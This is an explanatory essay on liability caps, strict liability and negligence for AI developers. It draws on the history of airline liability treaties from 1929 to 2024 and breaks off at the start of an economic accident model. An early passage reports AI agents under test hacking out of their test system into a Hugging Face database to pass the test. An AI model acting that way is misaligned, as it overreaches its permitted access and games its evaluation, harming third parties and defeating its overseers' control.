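# Capped and unlimited liability: the aviation record and the choice for AI developers

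## What liability caps, strict liability and unlimited liability mean

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability (Bracken, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to make the creators of AI liable for what they build.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. In most fields the duty has no upper limit, so a liable firm owes the whole loss. A few industries have had a liability cap, which is a legal maximum on the damages they must pay. A 1929 treaty capped what international airlines owed when a passenger died or was hurt, and governments argued over the cap for seventy years before they agreed to remove it. American nuclear plants have had a cap since 1957.

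It is unclear what a court would make an AI developer pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few American precedents on who owes damages when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) does harm, or on how careful its maker has to be. Both the developer and the user shape what a model does, which makes liability harder to assign. Lawmakers who want to settle the question still have most of the options open, and airlines have nearly a century of experience with one of them.

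### When a firm is liable

Strict liability determines when a firm must pay, and a cap limits how much, so a legislature can adopt both or neither. Arguments about AI often treat them as alternatives.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test system and into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to pass the test, as Pringle recounted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). To illustrate how the rules differ, suppose that the intrusion had cost Hugging Face $40 million and that it sued OpenAI.

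Under negligence, or fault-based liability, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI took less than reasonable care. One test of reasonableness compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, though *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that this test is disputed. If a stronger barrier around the test system would have cost $1 million and removed a 10% chance of the $40 million loss, it would have prevented an expected $4 million in harm, so leaving it out was careless. If the barrier had cost $10 million, leaving it out would have been reasonable. Common practice in the industry also matters, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points to emerging standards for outside audits and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

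A firm is negligent only about risks it should have foreseen, but agents can do harm in ways that are hard to predict. Developers will presumably argue in court that they could not have foreseen the harm. The same paper warns against accepting that argument too readily from companies that are confident in their forecasts of the benefits.

Presumed fault keeps the standard of reasonable care but reverses the burden of proof, so OpenAI would owe the $40 million unless it showed that it had been careful. This matters most where the firm holds the evidence. Under the 1929 airline treaty, the airline had to prove that it had taken all necessary measures, so a widow did not have to establish what had gone wrong in an aircraft that might be at the bottom of the sea. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests something similar for AI. If a developer keeps poor logs or retains them selectively, courts should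 treat the gap as evidence of a design defect, and the burden of proof can then shift to whoever was best placed to preserve the record.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. Hugging Face would need to show that the agents caused its loss, and OpenAI could not avoid liability by proving that its precautions were excellent. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts began applying strict liability to defective products in the middle of the twentieth century because injured people found it so hard to prove a manufacturer's negligence. Negligence is similarly hard to prove with AI systems, according to the paper, because their complexity obscures who made what mistake.

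A claimant can still lose under strict liability. In product cases, the claimant must normally show that the product was defective. Another version of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) counts the production of nuclear energy among them. This version covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a visitor who slips on the stairs of a nuclear plant still has to prove negligence. Defendants can also dispute causation. An AI developer, for example, might argue that the real cause of the harm was a user who jailbroke its model (tricked it past its safeguards).

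*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict liability for AI catastrophes. The only defences left to developers would be that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. Exclusivity, which determines who pays, often accompanies strict liability and a cap because nuclear law combines them, but the three are logically independent.

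A safe harbour, which protects firms that meet listed safety requirements, is also a rule about when a firm is liable. A firm that meets the requirements owes nothing for harm the safe harbour covers, but a firm that doesn't may owe full damages.

### How much the firm owes

Each of these rules can be combined with a cap or with liability for the full harm, and every combination has real examples.

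| When the firm is liable | With a cap | For the full harm |
|---|---|---|
| If the victim proves negligence | Doctors in California, where a 1975 law caps damages for pain and suffering | Drivers in most US car-crash cases |
| Unless the firm disproves fault | Airlines under the Warsaw Convention of 1929 | Airlines under the Montreal Convention of 1999, for damages above a threshold |
| Whether or not it was careless | US nuclear plants under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 | Makers of defective products, AI software included, under the EU's new Product Liability Directive |

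The Californian cap is partial, since it leaves medical bills and lost earnings uncapped. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is strictly liable for damages up to the threshold. For damages above it, the airline is liable without limit unless it proves that it was not at fault. The threshold changes the rule about fault and does not limit damages, though people sometimes mistake it for a cap.

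The European directive is the example closest to AI. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, it brings software and AI systems under strict liability and removes the old financial ceiling. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a day earlier than planned before the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Although the directive sets no cap on the amount, it covers only some kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people without proof of fault, but not for money the agent loses. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company.

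Caps take different forms, and the form can matter as much as the amount. A per-victim cap limits what the firm owes to each person, so the firm's maximum total liability rises with the number of victims. From 1966, airlines flying to or from the United States accepted a cap of $75,000 per passenger. An airline therefore owed at most $7.5 million if a crash killed 100 passengers, and at most $22.5 million if it killed 300.

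A per-event cap limits the total liability for an accident, however many people it harms. If the cap were the same $22.5 million, 300 victims could still receive $75,000 each, but 3,000 victims would receive $7,500 each and 30,000 would receive $750 each. The Price-Anderson Act sets a per-event cap, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes as the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry.

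An airline can accept a per-victim cap because it knows how many seats it has sold. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can't count its possible victims this way. One model may serve millions of people, and a failure could also affect people who have never used it. A per-victim cap would therefore do little to help a developer's insurer estimate the worst case. A per-event cap would help much more, but it would leave victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above the cap.

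A per-event cap also depends on what counts as one event. Older European product law let each country limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. heyData's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853*, a compliance vendor's guide, gives the old ceiling as €85 million for personal injury, which was the German figure. Under that rule, a thousand separate accidents, years apart, could all count against a single sum. This matters for AI because a flaw in a model is present in every copy of it. If a law treated all the harm from one flaw as one event, a cap that looked generous for a single accident might run out quickly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts similar disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

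### What liability is for, and whom it protects

Liability has two aims, deterrence and compensation, and a rule can advance one while doing little for the other. Deterrence gives a firm a reason to prevent harm, and it depends on what the firm expects to lose. Compensation makes good the victim's loss, and it depends on what the victim receives, from whatever source. For example, a fine that goes to the treasury deters firms but compensates no one, while a public fund that pays victims out of taxes gives firms no reason to prevent harm.

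Nuclear law shows that a liability regime can compensate victims without strengthening deterrence. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, the Price-Anderson Act combined strict liability with private and public insurance and a federal backstop, a promise to cover losses above what firms and insurers pay. A generous backstop can compensate victims in full while the operator's own liability remains capped. The choice between negligence and strict liability can also involve a trade-off between compensation and deterrence. *Acting with AI* favours examining who controlled what in many AI cases, but accepts that pure strict liability compensates victims better when no evidence of the interaction between person and machine survives.

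The need for liability also depends on whether the victim is a customer, because a customer deals with the firm before anything goes wrong. An airline passenger can choose another carrier, pay more for one with a better record, or buy insurance. If passengers could judge safety accurately, a dangerous airline would lose business even without liability law, so liability would add less to its incentive to be safe.

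That condition is doubtful, and it looks even more doubtful for some users of AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) examines AI tools that give legal help. Many of their users cannot afford a lawyer, so they are badly placed to sue over bad help, and many providers limit their own liability in the terms of service. These terms are in effect private caps set by contract. JPMorgan similarly uses a contract to leave losses from its AI agent with the customer, ActuIA reports. The law firm Reed Smith advises that, under the new European directive, companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability for software defects. JPMorgan's term would probably still be valid, because the directive does not cover lost money.

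Third parties are people who have no dealings with the firm, such as a householder under a flight path or a patient whose hospital loses power because someone used an AI model to attack the grid. They never agreed to any terms, and they cannot choose a safer developer or pay one to take more care. The case for liability as a deterrent is therefore stronger for them than for customers, but the law has tended to protect them less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer owes its customers a duty of care but only "may" owe one to members of the public who come into contact with its products. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

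The airline caps applied to passengers and not to people on the ground, which limits what one can carry over from aviation to AI. Much of the argument about frontier AI concerns catastrophes whose victims would mostly be third parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for instance, reserves its strict, capped and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents to third parties, outside ordinary product claims. A cap that was tolerable for passengers, who had bought a ticket, might be much harder to justify for third parties.

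### When a firm cannot pay

Even under unlimited liability, a firm cannot pay more than its assets and insurance. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. If the harm is large enough, this can happen to an honest firm that has not tried to shield its assets from the courts.

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and insurance combined, and causes an accident that does $10 billion of harm. The court orders it to pay $10 billion, but it pays $2 billion and goes bankrupt, leaving victims uncompensated for the other $8 billion. Liability also fails to deter the firm when it is deciding what to spend on safety. A precaution that would cut the damage from $10 billion to $5 billion is worth $5 billion to the public but nothing to the firm's owners, who would lose $2 billion either way. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* takes this reasoning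 from the legal economist Steven Shavell and finds the problem acute among young AI companies with little money.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes a firm's liability as "effectively capped" at its ability to pay. He doubts that any AI firm, even a large one, could by itself cover a catastrophe on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

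A legal cap therefore changes what victims collect only if it is lower than what the firm could have paid anyway. For the developer with $2 billion, a cap of $5 billion makes no difference to the victims of the $10 billion accident, while a cap of $500 million reduces their compensation by $1.5 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommends a cap well above what developers could pay from their own resources, together with a duty to carry insurance. If the developer had to insure itself up to a $5 billion cap, and could find an insurer willing to sell the policy, the victims would collect $5 billion, compared with $2 billion under a law with no cap and no insurance requirement.

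## How airline liability caps were set, contested and raised, 1929 to 2024

In October 1929, diplomats meeting in Warsaw agreed that an airline would owe at most 125,000 gold francs if a passenger died or was injured on an international flight. France had begun the project in 1925, and a committee of legal experts spent the next four years on a draft. The US Department of Justice (1987) called the project an "ambitious effort" to agree on private aviation law. The diplomats' agreement, the Warsaw Convention, took effect in 1933, and the United States joined in 1934.

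The gold franc was a unit of account equal to 65.5 milligrams of gold, nine-tenths pure, so the cap's value in any currency depended on the price of gold. The cap was worth about $4,900 in 1929 and about $8,300 after President Roosevelt devalued the dollar in 1934. Americans argued over the $8,300 figure for the next sixty years. Treaties since the 1970s have used the special drawing right (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, whose value follows a basket of major currencies. The last column of the table converts each limit into 2024 dollars with the US consumer price index.

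| Instrument | Figure per passenger | Dollars of the time | 2024 dollars | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Convention, 1929 | 125,000 gold francs | $4,900 in 1929, $8,300 from 1934 | $90,000, then $194,000 | Cap, which wilful misconduct lifted |
| Hague Protocol, 1955 | 250,000 gold francs | $16,600 | $194,000 | Cap, which intent or recklessness lifted |
| Montreal Agreement, 1966 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $726,000 | Cap on flights to, from or through the US, which wilful misconduct lifted |
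| Guatemala City Protocol, 1971 | 1,500,000 gold francs | $100,000 | $770,000 | Unbreakable cap, never in force |
| Montreal Protocol No. 3, 1975 | 100,000 SDR | about $120,000 | $700,000 | Unbreakable cap, never in force |
| Montreal Convention, 1999 | 100,000 SDR | $135,000 | $254,000 | Threshold, with no cap above it |
| Revision of December 2009 | 113,100 SDR | $177,000 | $259,000 | Threshold |
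| Revision of December 2019 | 128,821 SDR | $178,000 | $218,000 | Threshold |
| Revision of December 2024 | 151,880 SDR | $202,500 | $202,500 | Threshold |

The Hague Protocol doubled the cap, but American consumer prices had also doubled between 1934 and 1955, so the increase only restored the cap to its value when the United States joined. Incomes and court awards had risen much faster than prices. McGilchrist's *Special Contracts and the Malta Agreement* treats the airline limit as the most obvious example of a transport treaty that was out of date almost as soon as it took effect.

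The drafters had chosen gold partly because they expected it to hold its value, and it did. At the average market price in 2024, 125,000 gold francs would have been worth about $565,000. But after the dollar left the gold standard, American officials kept converting the cap at the last official price of gold, which made it about $10,000, and the Supreme Court accepted that method in a cargo case in 1984. Moore argues in *The New Montreal Liability Convention, Major Changes in International Air Law* that this removed the treaty's only protection against inflation.

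### What airlines gave in return

Passengers gained two protections in return for the cap. The airline had to disprove its own fault, as the previous section explained, and the treaty voided any ticket clause that excluded liability or set a lower limit. Airlines had used such clauses to escape liability altogether in countries that allowed them, so some passengers who could have recovered nothing before the treaty could now recover up to 125,000 francs.

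The cap did not apply if the airline had committed wilful misconduct or had let the passenger board without a proper ticket. The airline and passenger could also agree on a higher limit "by special contract". Nobody seems to have thought this provision important in 1929, but airlines later used it to raise the cap and then to abolish it, without waiting for governments to amend the treaty.

### Whether the reasons for a cap held up

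Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, gave his reasons for the cap in a letter sending the treaty to President Roosevelt. He expected a fixed limit to reduce litigation and give insurers a firmer basis for their rates, which would lower airlines' costs and eventually fares (Pratt, 1962, *Contractual Limitation of Servants' Liability in Air Carriage*). Others argued that the young industry needed protection and that one law should apply across many legal systems.

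The Dutch jurist Drion (1954) examined these arguments most fully, in *Limitation of Liabilities in International Air Law*. He considered eight reasons given for limits and, by Pratt's account, found substance in three. Only two of those apply to passengers. One is that a passenger with an unusually large amount to lose can insure the excess, and the other is that a fixed sum makes claims easier to settle.

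He therefore rejected the infant-industry argument, among others, though it had been plausible in 1929. *A Proposed Revision of the Warsaw Convention* gives a fatality rate for that year of 45 per 100 million passenger miles, or one death for about every 2,200 passengers who flew a thousand miles. One crash could have ruined an airline, according to *International Aviation* (Mead 1990), Senate testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Governments owned or heavily subsidised most airlines, so the cap also protected public money.

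By the time Drion wrote, this had changed. In 1954 Pan American earned $10.4 million on revenue of $218.9 million, and Trans World Airlines did about as well (Barnes, Gebo and Myers, 1976, *The Warsaw Convention*). An industry's infancy can justify a temporary cap, but the treaty had no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the cap. Any increase needed a new agreement that each country then had to ratify. The infancy argument also didn't justify making passengers subsidise airlines that governments were already subsidising openly.

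Insurability seems a better reason for a cap, because a cap lets an airline buy cover for everything it could owe, while unlimited liability will almost always leave some of the risk uninsured. But Drion argued, as Lu (1997) explains in *The Crisis of Unification of Private Air Law*, that insurability justifies a cap only if airlines that buy no insurance lose it. A 1933 treaty on damage to people on the ground had this rule, but the Warsaw Convention gave the cap to insured and uninsured airlines alike. Proposals to give AI developers a cap together with a duty to insure would meet his objection.

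Figures from later decades also suggest that insurers could have covered far more than the treaty required. *Liability Rules in the International Carriage of Passengers by Air* (FitzGerald 1966) reports that in 1966 the British government estimated the cost of insuring a $100,000 limit at 98 cents per thousand passenger miles, and the American estimate was 96 cents. That is about $3.35 for a passenger flying from New York to London. Insurers were more cautious, with some reason, because Pan American had just ordered a Boeing that could seat 490 people, and a single crash at a $100,000 limit might cost $49 million. Thirty years later, when removing the cap entirely was under debate, the European Commission put the effect on insurance at 0.1% to 0.35% of airlines' operating costs, according to Lu.

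Drion accepted that passengers could insure themselves. A banker's family loses more income than a student's, and if the airline must cover both in full, the student's fare helps to pay for the banker's cover. With a cap, the banker can buy extra insurance without the student helping to pay for it. But insurance is more expensive when passengers buy it individually. In 1990 a traveller at an American airport paid $10 for a policy worth $300,000, Mead told the Senate, while a collective scheme then under discussion would have covered much larger losses for about $3 a ticket.

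Passengers must also know that the cap exists. In *Lisi v. Alitalia-Linee Aeree Italiane*, decided in 1966, a federal appeals court held that a ticket had to give passengers a fair chance to protect themselves against the cap. Alitalia lost the protection of the cap because it had printed the notice too small. For two decades, American courts used similar reasoning to set the cap aside when the notice was in small type. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 1989.

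Quick settlement was the other reason for a cap that Drion accepted. In the early 1930s the cap worked well in this respect. $8,300 was then a good settlement for a death, and airlines often paid the full amount promptly, which spared them a trial and its newspaper coverage. But once the cap fell far below what a court would have awarded, families had good reason to refuse the money and try to prove wilful misconduct. Barnes and colleagues, drawing on a history by Andreas Lowenfeld and Allan Mendelsohn, say that by the late 1950s even $16,000 no longer persuaded claimants to settle quickly. By Mead's figures, cases that went to trial on wilful misconduct took about seven years on average, compared with four and a half for air crash trials generally.

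Uniform law was a benefit of the treaty, but it doesn't require a low cap, or any cap. Common rules on tickets, on which courts can hear a claim and on who has to prove fault would have provided most of that benefit. The low cap made the law less uniform, because countries that found it inadequate began to set their own higher limits.

The remaining argument for the cap is that passengers received a presumption of fault in exchange. Drion called this argument "basically unsound", at least for passengers. According to Lu, he argued that passengers aren't a single economic unit whose gains from the presumption could offset its losses from the cap. The presumption helps families who can't find out why the aircraft crashed, while the cap hurts families with large losses, including those who could have proved negligence without the presumption. He thought the ban on ticket clauses was a much better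 defence of the treaty.

### The Hague Protocol and the American threat to leave

The singer Jane Froman suffered severe injuries when a Pan American flying boat crashed in Portugal in 1943. She had enormous medical bills and lasting damage to her career, but she couldn't prove wilful misconduct, so the cap limited the airline's liability to $8,291. Her lawsuit ran into the 1950s and made the cap notorious in the United States.

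In 1955 a conference at The Hague doubled the cap. It also rewrote the exception for wilful misconduct, because countries had translated the French original in different ways. Under the new wording, the cap did not apply if the airline intended the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably follow. American officials maintained that the rewording changed nothing of substance, according to the State Department's history of these treaties in the US Senate's *Protocol to Amend the Convention for Unification of Certain Rules* (2002). Lee Kreindler, a lawyer for crash victims, thought the rewording would make the cap almost impossible to break.

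President Eisenhower sent the Hague Protocol to the Senate in 1959. His administration knew that the protocol's $16,600 limit would seem low, so it proposed a law requiring American airlines to buy accident insurance of up to $50,000 for each international passenger. Congress did not pass the insurance bill, which left the protocol with little chance of ratification. Senator Robert Kennedy was among those campaigning against the protocol in 1965. Most other countries ratified it, and it took effect among them in August 1963, as Welner notes in *The Continuing Attacks by American Courts on the Warsaw Convention*.

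Figures on settlements strengthened the opposition. Between 1950 and 1964, families in the United States received an average of $6,489 for a death covered by the Warsaw Convention and $38,499 for one that wasn't, according to FitzGerald. The Warsaw average was below the cap of $8,300, so many families didn't get the maximum.

On 15 November 1965 the United States gave formal notice that it would leave the treaty in six months. The main source for what followed is a 1967 history by Lowenfeld and Mendelsohn, who had worked on the negotiations as State Department lawyers. The United States offered to stay if airlines accepted a limit of $75,000 at once and there was a reasonable prospect of an international agreement on a limit near $100,000. Ninety-eight airlines had already offered $50,000 for flights to and from the United States, but the government had judged that too low.

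The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, called a special meeting in Montreal early in 1966. It was the best-attended legal meeting the agency had ever held, but it ended without agreement on a limit. Many poorer countries did not want to pay for American levels of compensation through their airlines' insurance premiums. The US State Department then negotiated directly with the airlines. In addition to the $75,000 limit, it now also demanded that they accept liability regardless of fault.

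The airlines gave way on 13 May 1966, two days before the American withdrawal would have taken effect. Thirty-four of them signed the Montreal Agreement, although three American airlines at first accepted only the higher limit. The agreement was a private contract between airlines that relied on the special-contract provision of 1929, and no legislature voted on it. The limit was $75,000 including legal fees, or $58,000 where a court awarded fees separately. Moore thinks the agreement was probably illegal, because the treaty voided any contract that was made before an accident and altered the treaty's rules on which law applied. The agreement lasted anyway, and in 1983 American regulators made participation compulsory for airlines serving the United States.

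Diplomacy had taken 26 years to double the cap. The United States, whose passengers every large airline wanted, then made a credible threat to leave the convention, and within six months the cap rose to more than four times the Hague figure. The new cap applied only to some international journeys, so protection depended on a passenger's itinerary. Barnes and colleagues note that a passenger flying from Paris to New York had $58,000 more protection than one flying from London to Montreal, although the risks were the same. Two people sitting side by side on a flight from New York to Boston could also be covered by different rules if one was going on to London. Kennelly (1975), in *Aviation Law*, cites a $5 million verdict for a single death on a domestic flight; the family might have received $75,000 if the passenger had held a ticket to London.

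### A higher cap that no one could break

Governments next tried to put the American terms into a treaty. The Guatemala City Protocol of 1971 raised the cap to about $100,000, with periodic increases, and made the airline strictly liable up to that amount. In exchange, it made the cap unbreakable, so passengers could no longer exceed it by proving wilful misconduct or showing that the ticket lacked a proper warning. Its terms meant it couldn't take effect without American ratification, which never came, and by 1975 only two countries had ratified it.

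Montreal Protocol No. 3, agreed in 1975, kept the same bargain but stated the cap as 100,000 special drawing rights (SDR), about $130,000 by 1990. It also let each country add its own compensation scheme. The American scheme, which airlines and officials revised several times, would have collected a surcharge on international tickets sold in the United States. It first offered up to $200,000 a passenger, then unlimited compensation for financial losses alone. By 1990 it covered both financial losses and suffering, up to $500 million for each aircraft, more than any single-aircraft disaster had ever cost.

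The value of an unbreakable cap to passengers depended on how often they could break the old one. Under the 1966 agreement, a family with a loss of $500,000 would receive $75,000 for certain and the other $425,000 only if it proved wilful misconduct. Under the new protocol, it would receive $130,000 for certain. Leaving aside delay and lawyers' fees, the old rule would be better for the family only if its chance of proving wilful misconduct was above 13%. The record suggests that few families had such a chance. From 1933 to 1990, claimants won wilful-misconduct verdicts in nine cases in American courts. One of those cases, over a 1974 crash in Bali, took fifteen years.

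Many senators still disliked the trade. In 1983 a majority voted for the protocols, but fell short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. The State Department's history attributes the failures of the 1980s and early 1990s largely to concern about the limits on what passengers could recover. The unbreakable cap also raised a question of principle, because it would have protected even an airline that had knowingly endangered its passengers. The compensation scheme would have paid the families in such a case, but with money from other passengers' tickets. Opponents also argued that ending litigation over fault would make airlines less careful, which Mead disputed in testimony.

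Mead and a presidential commission on aviation security both recommended ratifying the protocol in 1990. They argued that families would receive more money sooner, and that those who disagreed with an offer could more easily sue at home. The protocol added the passenger's own country to the places where claimants could sue, if the airline had an establishment there.

### What victims received

Between 1970 and 1982, American claimants under the Warsaw Convention received about $200,000 on average, according to Mead, while those under domestic law received about $490,000. Warsaw claimants therefore received about two-fifths of what others did, up from about a sixth in the settlements of 1950 to 1964. People on international flights may have had higher incomes, in which case the cap cost them more than the gap between these averages.

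An average of $200,000 is also well above the $75,000 cap, so airlines must have paid some families more than the cap to avoid a trial over wilful misconduct, or families must have collected from someone else. The treaty protected only the airline, so families could sue the aircraft's manufacturer for the full loss. Some also sued the United States government, as the US Department of Justice told the Supreme Court when explaining why the cap mattered to the government. A cap for one party gives claimants a reason to sue another party that has no cap, which may be why *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* would combine a cap for AI developers with exclusive liability.

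Families did not recover their full losses under uncapped liability either. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that compensation for air crashes in the United States generally covered only 39% of the financial loss, and less than that under the treaty. Because trials were uncertain, many families settled for too little. Litigation costs took about a fifth of what they received. The average case lasted more than two years, and families filed a lawsuit in almost two-thirds of cases. Some of the shortfall that critics blamed on the cap would therefore have existed without it.

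### How the cap fell

While the protocols waited for ratification, several governments set higher limits for their own airlines. Italy, West Germany and Britain had done so by 1990, with limits of up to $130,000. Lu found no sign that these increases had raised insurance rates.

Japan's airlines went further in November 1992 and gave up the cap. They accepted strict liability for the first 100,000 SDR of each passenger's damages. Above that, they would owe the full amount unless they proved they were not at fault. They used the same special-contract provision as the airlines of 1966, so again no treaty had to change. By then, Japanese payments for domestic crashes were far above any treaty limit. After a Boeing 747 crashed on a flight from Tokyo to Osaka in 1985, Japan Air Lines and Boeing paid about $400 million for some 500 victims, or about $800,000 each.

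The cap was also becoming a less reliable protection for airlines. In 1992 an American jury found that Pan American's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing amounted to wilful misconduct, which opened the airline to claims for the full harm. After such a verdict, an airline with capped insurance was arguably worse off than one insured for the whole loss.

In October 1995 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, adopted an agreement to waive the limits. A second agreement, which most of the same airlines signed, added strict liability up to 100,000 SDR. American regulators approved both early in 1997. By March 2002, 123 airlines accounting for more than 90% of the world's air transport had signed the waiver, according to the State Department's history. No treaty required them to give up the cap, which had been justified by the industry's infancy.

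The European Union made the same terms law for its own airlines. Regulation 2027/97, which applied from October 1998, removed the cap on both domestic and international flights. It also required airlines to make an advance payment within fifteen days of identifying who was entitled to compensation, to help families who might otherwise go months without income or compensation. For a death, the advance had to be at least 15,000 SDR.

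Governments then replaced the old treaty, partly because its amendments had become hard to follow. In 2000 a federal appeals court had to decide which version governed a claim over cargo flown between the United States and South Korea. The United States had joined the original Warsaw Convention but not the Hague Protocol, and South Korea had joined the Hague Protocol but not the original. The court concluded that the two countries had no air liability treaty in common. Delegates had already signed the replacement, the Montreal Convention, in May 1999, and it took effect in November 2003, after thirty countries had ratified it.

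### The two tiers of the Montreal Convention

The convention kept the two tiers that Japan's airlines had introduced, and the threshold between them is now 151,880 SDR, or about $202,500. An airline can avoid paying damages above that threshold only by proving that the damage was not due to its own negligence or other wrongdoing, or that a third party was solely to blame.

If a passenger dies and the family's loss is $1 million, the airline owes $202,500 however careful it was. It also owes the other $797,500 unless it can prove it wasn't at fault. If a maintenance error caused the death, the airline can't prove that and pays the full million. If another aircraft hit the plane on the runway through no fault of the airline's crew, the airline probably can, and the family must claim the rest from whoever was at fault. A court can reduce either amount if the passenger's own negligence contributed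 to the harm.

The convention excludes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. It also requires countries to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. This insurance requirement meets Drion's objection of 1954, although by then the cap it could have helped justify was gone. Passengers can usually sue in their own country if the airline operates there, an idea carried over from the failed protocols.

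Unlike the 1929 cap, the threshold roughly keeps up with prices. ICAO reviews it every five years, using average inflation in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR. If inflation since the last revision exceeds 10%, ICAO notifies governments of a new figure, which takes effect six months later without ratification unless a majority of them object. The 2014 review produced no change because inflation had stayed below 10%. The most recent review found inflation of 17.9%, according to Augusta Abogados' *Revision of the limits of liability under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024), and raised the threshold from 128,821 SDR. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) confirms that the new figure applies from 28 December 2024. The dollar value comes from ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation*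 (2024), which uses the October 2024 exchange rate.

Even so, the threshold has lost about a fifth of its value in American prices since 1999, because reviews count inflation only from 2003 and American prices have risen faster than the average. In 2024 dollars, it is now close to the 1934 cap. But inflation does much less harm when it erodes a threshold than when it erodes a cap. If the threshold were half as high, the family in the example would still receive its full million from a negligent airline. It would receive less only if the airline could disprove fault.

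Tickets still carry a notice about limits of liability. IATA (2024) has airlines use this notice to tell passengers that there are "no financial limits" for death or bodily injury, and then to give the SDR figure.

Moore argues that every passenger knew roughly what to expect under the old treaty, whereas under the new one the value of a life depends on where each victim lived and which court hears the case. He describes the new system as the American liability system applied to the rest of the world. His criticism has some force, since a crash with a hundred victims may now require courts to value losses under the laws of many countries. However, much of the old cap's uniformity came from paying people with very different losses the same inadequate sum.

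Some passengers are still subject to an older cap because the Montreal Convention covers a journey only if the countries of departure and destination have both joined, or if the journey starts and ends in one member country with a stop abroad. On routes where one country has not joined, an older limit can apply unless the airline has waived it. The Warsaw Convention had 152 parties, according to ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014).

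### Harm on the ground, and the limit after 11 September 2001

None of these agreements covers people an aircraft kills or injures on the ground, and governments have never agreed on how to handle their claims.

The Rome Convention of 1952 made the operator of a foreign aircraft strictly liable for damage on the ground, but capped its liability for each accident at an amount that rose with the aircraft's weight. It also capped liability for each person killed or injured at 500,000 gold francs, or about $33,000. An early Boeing 747 weighed up to 333 tonnes at take-off, so the cap for one accident was about 39 million gold francs, or $2.6 million. If one had fallen on a town and killed 500 people, their families would have received at most about $5,200 each, and less if the owners of damaged buildings also claimed.

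About fifty countries joined the convention, but the United States and Britain did not, so claims there depend on national law. British law has made aircraft owners strictly liable for harm on the ground since 1920, and today it sets no cap. The airline industry therefore grew up in Britain, one of its main centres, under strict liability to people on the ground, even though it supposedly could not survive full liability to its passengers.

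The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed how large harm on the ground could be. Within days, insurers gave notice that they would cut airlines' cover for third-party losses from war and terrorism to $50 million per event, and governments had to provide the rest so that aircraft could keep flying. On 21 September Congress passed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited their liability for the attacks to the insurance they had held on 11 September, about $1.5 billion per aircraft. For terrorist acts in the following 180 days, the government could take over an airline's third-party losses above $100 million.

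Unlike the 1929 cap, this one was set after the harm had happened, when damages could have bankrupted two of the country's largest airlines. The law in which Congress imposed it also created a taxpayer-funded compensation fund, which paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. Those who accepted payment gave up the right to sue the airlines, as about 97% of the families of the dead did. Awards for a death averaged about $2 million, many times what any airline treaty had ever guaranteed.

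In 2009 governments tried again to agree on liability for ground damage and drew up two treaties. One, for ordinary accidents, resembles the Montreal Convention. The operator is strictly liable up to an amount that depends on the aircraft's weight, from 750,000 SDR for the smallest to 700 million SDR for the largest. Above that amount, its liability is unlimited unless it proves it was not at fault. The other treaty covers terrorism and similar attacks. It keeps a cap on the operator's liability in most cases and adds an international fund that would pay up to 3 billion SDR more for each event. The industry would finance the fund through charges on passengers and cargo. Each treaty needs 35 ratifications to take effect, and neither has come close to that number.

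## How a cap changes the incentive to take care

Opponents of the protocols that would have made the airline cap unbreakable argued that airlines would become less careful. Economists study this with a simple model of accidents, which compares what a firm pays for care with what it expects to lose if something goes wrong. In the model, a cap weakens the incentive to take care only if it is lower than the harm an accident would do. The size of the effect depends on how far the cap falls below the harm and on whether the firm is strictly liable or liable only for negligence.

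### The accident model

Suppose a firm spends x dollars on care, and an accident would do H dollars of harm. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care minimises their sum, x + p(x)H. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by one dollar. In symbols, −p′(x)H = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes with spending.

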